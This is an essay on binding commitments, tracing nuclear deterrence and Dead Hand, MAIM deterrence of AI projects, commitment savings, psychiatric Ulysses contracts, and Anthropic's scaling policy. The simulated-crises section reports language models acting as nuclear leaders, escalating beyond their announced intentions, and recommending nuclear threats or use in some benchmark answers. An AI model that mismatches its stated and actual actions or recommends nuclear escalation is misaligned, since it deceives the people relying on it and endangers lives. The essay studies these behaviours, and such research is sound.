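Suppose a government would lose 10 by giving way in a crisis and 100 in a nuclear war. It will never choose war over giving way, but a 5% chance of war is an average loss of only 5, so it may run that risk if it expects its rival to back down. A rival that stands to gain only 4 should back down, because holding out would give it a 95% chance of gaining 4, worth 3.8 on average, and a 5% chance of losing 100, an average loss of 5.

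The threat is believable only because it could end in war. If the rival also has 10 at stake, a 5% risk will not make either side give way. Each may then run the risk again, hoping the other will give way first, and after ten rounds the chance that war has broken out is 40%.

The risk must also end when the other side complies. If a climber will keep edging outwards even after getting what he asked for, his partner has no reason to agree.

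Governments have created such risks by delegating authority. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. An enemy could not be sure of preventing retaliation by killing the president, but more people could start a nuclear war by mistake.

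### Perimeter

A threat is most fully irreversible when a machine will retaliate without human approval. The nearest real case is Perimeter, a Soviet system often called Dead Hand. Its purpose was to get a launch order to the missiles even if an attack had destroyed the normal lines of command.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart. Blair learned from people who designed and operated Perimeter that this was an exercise. A radio station near Moscow sent an order to the first missile, which carried a transmitter and relayed the order in flight to the second, in Kazakhstan. The second missile then launched itself towards a test range in Kamchatka.

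Accounts disagree about what people had to do. Blair wrote that once the General Staff, the highest military body, had activated the system, a small team carried out some mechanical procedures and the rest was automatic. The interviews in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) conflict with one another. General Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had explored an automatic trigger but stopped because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several other officials said that the military had deployed one, for use only in a crisis.

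Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives the most detailed account of the procedure:

1. In peacetime, the system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. The country's leaders first had to issue a preliminary command that connected it.
2. A reserve command post then had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and that it had lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff's central command post.
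3. Someone in the chain of command still had to assess the situation and decide whether to launch.

Podvig concludes that the system never operated in a fully automatic mode, although outsiders don't know how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had. A Soviet document supports this. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for fully automated retaliation had not received enough attention. He would have had little reason to complain if the military had already deployed it. Belyakov wanted to activate the system in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary" (Podvig 2006, *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*).

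Perimeter could deter the United States only if the United States knew about it. The Soviet Union did not try to explain its command procedures to the United States, so Perimeter was a poor equivalent of the general's burnt bridge. It was more useful for preserving leaders' choice to wait, because leaders who trust that their forces can retaliate after an attack don't have to fire at the first warning. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

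### What happens when the alarm is false

An automatic threat carries itself out whenever its sensors report an attack, including when they are wrong.

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that several missiles were rising from the United States. The alarm apparently went automatically to the General Staff. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, saw nothing on the visual display and reported that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve many more missiles, and that the satellite system was new and unreliable. Podvig thinks the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is exaggerated, because his superiors would probably have recognised the error too, and at that stage they could at most have issued the preliminary command.

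Podvig describes other, similar incidents. In 1978, the commander of a radar site ran a training programme for a visiting official without telling his superiors, and command centres up to the General Staff received a report of a Chinese missile attack. The army command centre cancelled the report about seven minutes before the reported missiles would have landed. In the mid-1970s, about 30 missile command centres received an order to go on alert because of a malfunction, and only one obeyed.

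American warning systems failed as well. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip put imaginary Soviet missiles on the displays at several command centres. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes how officers at these centres could compare two sets of displays, one with the central analysis and one with data directly from some of the sensors.

A machine programmed to launch on a warning could have started a war in several of these cases. A machine that waited for actual nuclear explosions would not have, so designers can reduce the danger without putting a person in charge, but they cannot remove it. RAND treats a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war. Activating the system only in a crisis limits how long the danger lasts, but Blair thought an accidental launch was most likely during a crisis.

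It is also unclear how much credibility automation adds. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO countries that might intervene. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones. There was some evidence in all three groups that automating the threat made it more credible or effective, but the results were inconsistent. Compared with vague threats, automated threats also increased the public's support for military spending and reduced its support for nuclear disarmament. A state that automated its arsenal might therefore win one confrontation but face better-armed enemies later.

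### The promise inside a threat

A threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if he believes stopping will save him. Schelling made this point, but discussions of deterrence often leave it out. The threatener has to commit both to punishing defiance and to sparing those who comply.

Suppose state A threatens to strike B if B races to develop AI. Holding back is worth 3 to B and racing is worth 5, but a strike leaves B with −10 whether it races or holds back.

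| Chance that A strikes even if B holds back | Chance of a strike needed to stop B from racing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13% |
| 25% | 35% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 75% | 78% |
| 100% | none is enough |

Even a fairly doubtful threat will deter B if B fully trusts A not to strike if it holds back, but a certain threat won't deter B if it expects a strike whatever it does. False alarms weaken deterrence in the same way as bad faith, because they also mean that B may suffer for something it didn't do. Automating the threat makes B more likely to be punished if it races, but it may also make B more likely to be punished even if it holds back.

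The superpowers were bad at reassuring each other. When the Soviet Union promised in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first, Western governments were sceptical. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union had neither a plan nor the ability to launch a first strike against American strategic forces, but the United States had interpreted new Soviet missiles as an attempt to acquire that ability. Nearly all the Soviet officials in the interviews had thought the United States was preparing a first strike, partly because American missile silos looked too poorly protected to be meant for retaliation.

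A promise not to attack is harder to automate than a threat, because it has to hold every day for as long as the attacker has the means. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader. North Korea's government said the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya easier to invade. Whether or not that accusation was fair, the episode made later promises to North Korea less believable.

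States can credibly promise not to strike first by removing the benefit of doing so. If each side can retaliate after a first strike, neither has much to gain by striking first, so each can expect the other to hold back without trusting its intentions. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences partly for this reason, since leaving each country vulnerable to retaliation reassured the other.

### Threatening to disable a rival's AI project

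*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies deterrence to the race for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The first state to get it could dominate the others if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. The paper argues that rivals will therefore disable any project that seems likely to succeed, and that states expecting this will not try. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

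*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the vulnerability needed for deterrence already exists, because large AI projects are much easier to disrupt than to protect. It doubts that a voluntary moratorium would work, since each side would suspect the other of secret work without verification, and states would break their treaties without the threat of force. In terms of the earlier models, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would supply the exit cost that a treaty lacks.

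The threat to disable a dangerous project has a clear advantage over the threat of nuclear retaliation, because carrying it out prevents the harm, whereas firing missiles can't bring back a destroyed city. A state may therefore want to carry out the threat when the time comes, without needing a doomsday machine to force it to act. The declining state in Fearon's model of preventive war attacks for the same reason.

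Hendrycks and colleagues also address reassurance. They want states to distinguish bids for dominance from ordinary AI services, and to open their data centres to inspection so that rivals don't have to guess. They recommend formal understandings against fortifying the largest data centres, similar to the ABM Treaty. These measures matter as much as the threat, because a government that expected rivals to disable its data centres whatever it ran on them would have no reason to hold back.

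Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in covert action because it causes less diplomatic trouble. But secrecy works against deterrence, which requires everyone to know who acted and why. A government cannot learn from a punishment that it doesn't recognise as one, and it may blame a rival for an ordinary breakdown.

### Red lines, visibility and nerve

Critics doubt that states could make the threat work in practice. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected that the proposal lacks a clear red line. One candidate is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves. Outsiders might not see this begin, and might have too little time to respond if they did, so he suggested drawing the line earlier.

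Peter Wildeford made a related case in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state may not know how far a rival's AI has advanced, and disabling a project may only delay it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) questioned whether the threat is credible. A state might decide that attacking a nuclear power's project is too dangerous, or the other side might refuse to back down.

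These objections are connected. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival's project succeeded, and would lose 10 from the likely retaliation if it disabled the project.

| Stage of the project | Chance that it will succeed if left alone | Chance that an attack stops it | Average loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 80% | 4 |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | 20 |
| Late | 90% | 10% | 9 |

With these invented numbers, attacking benefits the state only in the middle stage, and the state has to recognise that stage when it comes. An earlier red line would be easier to enforce but less credible, since the state would lose 10 by attacking to prevent a loss of 4. Its rival would believe the threat only if the state would lose more than 6 on top of that 4 by failing to act. An early red line therefore needs a deliberate penalty for backing out, which MAIM at first seemed to make unnecessary.

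Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that deterrence has never required perfectly clear lines or perfect information, that states can clarify the lines by talking to each other, and that large projects are hard to hide from intelligence agencies. They also thought a threat to its survival would give a state enough reason to act.

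They are right that deterrence does not require certainty. A government might well abandon an expensive project if it saw a one-in-three chance of losing it. But the ambiguity that makes a government cautious about racing also makes it unsure what it can safely do. Nuclear deterrence can work with vague lines partly because nobody builds or fires a nuclear weapon in the course of ordinary business, whereas a company may approach dangerous AI just by improving a commercial product. The reply supports negotiating clear limits more than it shows that deterrence already works.

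False alarms would do less damage than in the nuclear case if the response stayed limited. A government can restart or rebuild a data centre that someone has wrongly disabled. Hendrycks and colleagues mention off-switches that several states would control jointly. States could accept making such a response fairly automatic because its effects are reversible.

### Simulated crises

Researchers have begun to study threats by having language models act as national leaders. In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, each side announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do, without seeing the other's choice. Occasionally the software replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

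Threats mostly failed. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to attacks. The models could make eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to surrender, but never made any.

The games did not test irrevocable threats, because the models could not bind themselves to anything, but they illustrate what happens when one of the two commitments is missing. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's opponents believed that it would do what it said, but both its statements and its actions were mostly restrained. They exploited this, and it lost all four of those games against other models. Claude, by contrast, usually went further than it had announced when it took actions above the lowest levels, so an opponent had little reason to think that backing down would satisfy it.

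Payne also concludes that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. The evidence for this is weak. Two copies of Claude rated each other as credible and finished their game in seven turns, but two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as credible and played for 40. Two copies of Gemini, which distrusted each other, reached the nuclear level in the first turn. Each of these pairs played only one game.

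GPT-5.2 twice chose a severe step short of all-out nuclear war, and both times a random accident escalated it to all-out war. Schelling's climber runs the same risk of a disaster he did not choose.

Handing a decision to a language model would not necessarily make a threat predictable either. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and asked each question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. Newer models may be more consistent, but a government that relied on one like these would be leaving something to chance, even if it did not intend to.

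### Keeping a person in the decision

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the United States and China appeared to extend the idea to other weapons. After the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two governments had already agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

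This choice keeps the decision reversible up to the last moment. Each government gives up whatever credibility it might have gained from an automatic threat, but keeps someone who can dismiss a false alarm, as Petrov did. The choice also reassures the other side, which has less reason to fear an attack that nobody ordered.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of major ones, and he did not define a major action or explain what counts as involvement. An officer who approves each strike is involved, but so is a leader who only switches on an automatic system at the start of a crisis. Even Belyakov's proposal would have met that weaker standard, since the high command had to activate the system.

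Bessent described no means of checking compliance and no penalty for breaking the understanding. Counting missiles is much easier than finding out whether a weapon's software waits for a person's approval, and a government could remove that step with an update. In peacetime, both governments have good reasons to keep control of their weapons, so the understanding may hold without any penalty for leaving it. A government would be tempted to break it in a war if it believed that waiting for a person to decide was causing it to lose.

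## People who bind themselves: locked savings and psychiatric Ulysses contracts

A government that promises to keep people in control of its weapons may change its mind in a war. Individuals face a similar problem when they plan to save money or take medication but expect to give up later. They have no rival to convince, but research on them can show whether people want commitments that are hard to undo, how strong these commitments must be, and whom they harm.

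### Savings accounts with a lock

In *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?* (2019), Beshears, Choi and colleagues tested whether a stiffer penalty deters savers. They gave 495 American adults $50, $100 or $500 to divide between two accounts for up to a year. One account allowed withdrawals at almost any time. The other restricted withdrawals until a date the saver chose, and the researchers randomly varied how strict the restriction was. If both accounts pay the same interest, a saver who trusts herself has no reason to use the restricted one.

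| Rule on early withdrawal | Share put in the restricted account, same interest | Share with one point more interest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% penalty | 39% | 58% |
| 20% penalty | 45% | about 60% |
| Not allowed | 56% | about 60% |

At equal interest, the strictest account attracted the most money. The difference between the two penalties could be due to chance, but the ban attracted significantly more than either. When the restricted account paid more interest, strictness made no difference. The researchers' explanation is that the extra interest also attracted people who saw no need to bind themselves, and that a strict rule put them off while attracting others.

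In a second experiment, 550 people each divided $100. They put 54% into an account that banned early withdrawals and 46% into one with a 10% penalty. Another version allowed early withdrawals only in a financial emergency, but savers just had to type a sentence attesting to one, and the website accepted any text. This account attracted 45%, significantly less than the outright ban. That fits the models in which a free escape clause is worth little if nobody can verify emergencies.

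To test whether the restrictions worked, the researchers ignored the choices of a random half of these savers and put all their money in the unrestricted account. Across all versions, this group withdrew significantly more, but in the version with the emergency exit, the two halves behaved similarly. Beshears and colleagues could not see the savers' other accounts, so some of the extra saving may have come out of those.

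These experiments favour strong commitments over weak ones. But the money was a small windfall, and probably few savers expected an emergency that they could solve only with this money. The earlier treaty model also favours strong commitments when the chance of an emergency is near zero.

### Commitments that harm the people who make them

Results were more mixed among savers with less money to spare. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account locked until the client reached a date or savings target of their choice, and 202 (28%) accepted. The offer raised average savings by 81%, but half of those who opened an account made no deposit after the first. Only six of the 62 who had chosen a target amount reached it within a year.

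Those last figures come from *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018), which describes a later experiment in the Philippines with 913 people from low-income areas. Everyone received a personal savings plan and an ordinary bank account containing 100 pesos, about $2.40. John then offered half of them a contract that made the plan binding. Those who accepted would make a fixed deposit every week or two, and if they stopped, a penalty they had set themselves would go to charity. Another quarter could open a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested, and the rest received no further offer.

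The binding contract raised savings by an average of 429 pesos per person offered it, even though only 27% accepted. The locked account, which 42% accepted, raised savings by 148 pesos per person offered. But 55% of those who signed the binding contract defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after the account opened, which means few defaulters had saved more in the meantime. The locked account also hurt some clients. After opening it, 79% never made another deposit, and those who had chosen a target amount could not get their first deposit back until they reached the target. Many would eventually lose it to the bank's fees for inactive accounts.

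John thinks that many people chose too low a penalty because they underestimated their own temptation. Suppose a woman expects that spending the money instead of depositing it will be worth 140 pesos to her, so she sets a penalty of 150. If it turns out to be worth 200, she will spend the money and lose the 150. Without the contract, she would still have spent the money but kept the 150. The two states in the hold-or-race game were in the same position when the exit cost was only 0.5.

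Most clients either stopped right after the first deposit or completed the whole plan, whereas defaults caused by bad luck would probably have occurred at various points. People who seemed more aware of their own inconsistency were also less likely to sign, but those who did sign set higher penalties and defaulted less. These are only correlations, and John inferred people's self-awareness from their survey answers.

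John describes a similar pattern in a trial by Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), who offered smokers an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. The offer raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points, but 66% of those who signed up failed and lost an average of 277 pesos. Some of those who failed may still have benefited from trying.

The harm in these trials came mostly from commitments that were too weak to overcome temptation, not from people being unable to back out in an emergency. Governments negotiating an AI agreement could make the same mistake, since a low penalty for backing out is easier to agree on and each government may underestimate how tempted its successors will be to do so.

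### How a psychiatric Ulysses contract works

The stakes are higher in psychiatry, where a Ulysses contract authorises others to hold a person to an earlier decision against her later wishes. Someone with bipolar disorder may spend her savings and refuse medication during a manic episode, while feeling better than ever. When she is well, she may want her doctors to treat her early in the next episode even if she objects.

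The Netherlands allows this under its compulsory mental health care act, which took effect in 2020. The text published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publication service, sets out the procedure for a "self-binding declaration":

1. A patient aged 16 or over writes the declaration with the clinician responsible for her care. They describe the circumstances in which she must receive compulsory care, what care she may receive and for how long, what will end it, and when the declaration expires.
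2. An independent doctor or another approved expert certifies that she can reasonably weigh her own interests. The patient, the clinician and the institution's medical director then sign.
3. If the circumstances arise, a public prosecutor applies to a court, with a statement from a psychiatrist who has not treated her for at least a year.
4. A judge rules within three working days, instead of the usual three weeks, and can at first authorise care for up to six months.

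The patient can change or withdraw the declaration only through the same steps she took to make it. She therefore cannot cancel it once she has lost the capacity to make one. Internetconsultatie.nl's *Memorie van toelichting*, the official explanation of a draft amendment, states that doctors should still apply the declaration if she resists and cannot reasonably weigh her interests at that point, provided the act's other requirements are met.

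The judge must also find that her disorder is leading to serious harm, that voluntary care is impossible, and that the compulsory care is proportionate, likely to work and the least burdensome option. A patient cannot waive these protections. The declaration mainly gets her treatment sooner and lets her choose it in advance, although the judge may order different care if her choice would not prevent the harm.

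Under the draft amendment, the independent psychiatrist would also have to confirm that the circumstances in the declaration had arisen, which would guard against a clinician acting too readily. Doctors could sometimes begin compulsory care before the judge ruled, so that delay would be less likely to defeat the declaration's purpose.

### Advance choices in England and Wales

The *Mental Health Act 2025* takes a different approach in England and Wales, introducing "advance choice documents" in which a person with capacity records decisions, wishes or feelings about future psychiatric care in case she later lacks capacity. Health bodies must provide information about these documents and help some people write them. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) notes that clinicians must consider the documents, but that Parliament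 did not follow a joint committee's recommendation to create a statutory right to make one. NHS Providers, which represents health service organisations, says clinicians who depart from a document will have to give a reason.

A valid advance refusal has more force than a preference. Under another section of the *Mental Health Act 2025*, doctors who want to give a detained patient medicine she refused in advance will normally need a "compelling reason" and a second doctor's written certification. The second doctor must first consult a nurse and another professional involved in her treatment. A compelling reason exists if no appropriate alternative is available, or if she has refused all the alternatives too. A patient who refuses one drug but accepts another is therefore better protected than one who refuses them all. Separate rules cover urgent treatment.

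| | Netherlands | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| What a person can do in advance | Agree to compulsory care that she may later resist | Record preferences and refuse particular treatments |
| Who takes part | Patient, clinician, medical director and an independent expert | The person, with help if she gets it |
| What triggers it | The circumstances she described, together with serious harm | Possible admission, detention or hospital treatment when she lacks capacity |
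| Who decides | A judge | Clinicians, with a second doctor if they want to override a refusal |
| How she can withdraw it | By the same steps as making it | For an advance refusal, at any time while she has capacity |

A Dutch patient can use her declaration to make doctors act when she later objects, whereas an English patient's document is most powerful when she uses it to tell them not to act, though neither is absolute. The English provisions did not take effect when the act became law. The law firm Hempsons, in its guide *The Mental Health Act 2025*, expected most of the act's changes to take about two more years and full implementation to take up to ten.

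### What patients want, and what directives achieve

Many people with bipolar disorder like the idea of binding themselves. Gergel and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed written answers from 565 people in Britain who said they had the diagnosis. Self-binding directives were supported by 463 (82%) and opposed by 65 (12%), while 37 were ambivalent. Among supporters, 89% said their main reason was that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Opponents cited practical problems and human rights, and some thought their judgement was still valid when they were ill.

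The respondents volunteered for an online survey, so they may not be typical. They were also judging an idea rather than signing a document that would put them in hospital. In the Philippine experiments, 27% to 42% of people accepted a real commitment.

The evidence on the effects of ordinary advance directives is better. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission Among People With Mental Illness* (Tinland et al., 2022) reports a randomised trial in France of 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, all of whom had been in hospital involuntarily within the past year. The researchers invited 196 of them to write a directive with help from a peer worker, someone who had experienced mental illness, and the other 198 received their usual care. Over the next year, 27% of the first group had a compulsory admission,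 compared with 40% of the second.

The directives in this trial recorded patients' preferences but did not authorise doctors to enforce them against a later refusal. The overall rate of admission did not differ significantly between the groups, so some patients who would otherwise have been taken to hospital by force may have gone voluntarily. The trial cannot separate the effect of the document from that of the peer worker's support. If anything, it suggests that a plan can help without binding anyone, perhaps because patients and doctors prepare for a crisis together. Whether a binding version would do better is unknown.

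### Whether the earlier self may rule the later one

The main moral objection to Ulysses contracts is that the consequences fall on the signer's later self, who is refusing treatment. She may have learned something since she signed, for example that a drug has side effects she cannot stand. Even if she hasn't, it isn't obvious why her earlier wishes should count for more than her present ones.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives away the land and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. In middle age he does ask. Parfit suggests that she might reasonably think that she made her promise to the young man, and that the older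 one cannot release her from it.

Defenders of psychiatric contracts reply that their case is different because the later refusal comes from someone with impaired capacity. They argue that when a patient cannot weigh her interests, someone else has to decide, and following her own earlier instructions respects her more than following a doctor's opinion. Most supporters in the survey by Gergel and colleagues justified self-binding similarly. The Dutch government also appealed to the patient's free will when it proposed an earlier self-binding law. In a memorandum published by Officiële bekendmakingen, it acknowledged that judges, psychiatrists and patients' organisations had warned of misuse, and it promised safeguards to ensure that anything done against a patient's will was what she had freely wanted.

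This is a good reply when a patient has clearly lost capacity, but capacity can be hard to judge. According to the explanation published by Internetconsultatie.nl, it fluctuates and depends on the decision at hand, so any test is only a snapshot. Treatment under the contract may also work best at the start of an episode, but the patient's judgement is still partly intact then, which makes her objection hardest to dismiss.

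The reply does not apply to the Russian, who in middle age fully understands what he is asking for, or to the savers, who were tempted but not incapable. We can justify holding savers to their contracts because they agreed to small, limited losses. It would be much harder to justify locking up a competent adult because she once asked for it.

### Whether the comparison carries to states

A government that breaks an AI agreement will usually resemble the middle-aged Russian more than the patient. It will have reasons, some of which may be good. No independent expert can certify that it has lost the capacity to decide, as a psychiatrist can for a patient. If voters elected it to leave the agreement, it may have a stronger claim to speak for the country than the government that signed.

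Elster's second thoughts in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) further weaken the comparison. He points out that constitutions often bind other people, whereas the main justification for self-binding is that the restrained person once agreed to it. A patient made her own declaration, but citizens who opposed a treaty or were born after it never agreed to it. Elster also doubts that the people who write constitutions are calmer than those who must live under them, since countries tend to write them in periods of upheaval. Similarly, a treaty that governments signed in a panic after an AI disaster might not deserve more respect than their later decision to leave it.

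Elster also doubts that a society can enforce its commitments against itself. Ulysses relied on a crew who could not hear the Sirens, and a Dutch patient relies on a judge, but a society has no outside enforcer and can undo its commitments whenever it really wants to. Elster allows a partial exception for powers that a country hands to international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund.

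This objection is strongest if we think of a state as one person, but in practice one part of a state can restrain another. Under the Dutch rule, withdrawing a declaration takes the same steps as making it, which suggests that a state could require the same approval for leaving a treaty as for joining it. The United States usually hasn't required this. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty in 1972, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it without the Senate's consent, and a federal court dismissed a lawsuit by members of the House who objected. In 2023, Congress passed a law forbidding a president to leave NATO without either a two-thirds vote in the Senate or a new act of Congress. Nobody knows whether the courts would enforce the law, and Congress could repeal it. Still, a president who wanted to leave would need help from people who might not want to.

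Treaty partners are outside the state and can penalise it for leaving, but they are a poor substitute for Ulysses' crew, who wanted him to survive. A rival in an AI race might hold a state to its promise during a real emergency because the rival would gain from the damage, or might release the state because the rival wanted to leave too. An international body with no stake in the race could act as the judge and decide whether an emergency was real, but it could not physically restrain a nuclear power that rejected its ruling.

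The comparison suits companies better, because courts and regulators can hold a company to a contract or a licence. A company's safety policy binds the company only if it contains something these outsiders can enforce.

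## The record of AI companies' promises to limit themselves

AI companies have mostly limited themselves through policies they wrote themselves and can change. Anthropic has the longest record because it was the first developer to publish rules on when it would stop. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

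Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into safety levels, following the example of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set requirements for security and release at each level. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it became able to build a more dangerous model before it could meet the requirements for that level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The promise to pause depended on how dangerous Anthropic's own models were. Anthropic could loosen its rules because of competition only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and even then only in consultation with governments.

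Changing the policy was much easier. Anthropic needed the approval of its board, which first had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, but did not need the trust's consent. The company also had to publish any change before it took effect, but a day's notice would have been enough, whereas the INF Treaty required six months. Anthropic therefore risked little except its reputation by backing out.

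Anthropic soon began using this power to loosen its commitments. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that the old schedule had led teams to test frequently at the expense of quality. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that its level 3 security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that stolen models were not the main danger at that level. It activated level 3 safeguards for the first time that same month. Each change had a plausible reason, and a testing schedule fixed in 2023 might well have become useless. But Anthropic was deciding how strict a requirement should be just before it had to meet it.

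Anthropic also widened the exception for competition. A footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent measures and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Escape clauses in trade agreements similarly impose obligations on the party that uses them.

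### What changed in version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, effective the same day. The company dropped its promise to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptably low. It also stopped specifying safeguards for models several steps ahead, and changed protection against theft by foreign governments from a planned requirement into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did.

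Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company probably could not meet the highest requirements alone. RAND, for example, had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not yet possible. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company added that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, but acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

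Anthropic replaced the pause with risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. It writes a risk report every three to six months, covering public models and some unreleased ones, to explain why it thinks it is right to proceed. The board and the trust must both approve a report if its case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models make the world dangerous anyway. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as ambitious but achievable, and says explicitly that they are not hard commitments.

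Anthropic met at least one of these goals early. It had aimed to build, by January 2027, a system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026. This is some evidence that a company can keep a promise it is free to drop, although Anthropic judged its own success. It had also chosen the goal partly because it expected to reach it, so the result is little evidence of whether it would keep promises that seriously slowed it down. Researchers who study treaties face the same problem when states comply with agreements that require little of them.

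### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains an appendix of conditional commitments. The table is based on version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July.

| Scenario | Condition | What Anthropic promises | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | Very little, since the answer depends on unreleased models |
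| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good overall | What competitors publish, but not what they leave out |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better precaution, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay | Whether the precaution exists, but not what it would cost Anthropic |

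Anthropic's promise can require it to give up its lead, if it has one, but never to fall behind. With a six-month lead, for example, it may have to spend up to six months on safety. The promise is therefore fairly believable, because Anthropic would gain little by breaking it, but it is irrelevant in a close race, when there is little or no lead to give up.

The two companies at the start of this subject would each hold back if they were sure of the other, and the scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures comes closer to giving them that assurance. But every competitor near the frontier must have such measures. If there are five, and each independently has an 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all five are careful is only 33%, so Anthropic would need strong evidence about each of them. If even one is careless and close behind, neither promise to delay applies.

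Suppose a rival adopted the same appendix. If both companies could make a strong case for safety, a company that fell below the other's standard would have to delay. But if neither could, both could race without breaking a promise. The same was true of the computer programs that read each other's code.

The appendix also changed what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. Under the appendix, the company has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so uncertainty about them releases it from the promise.

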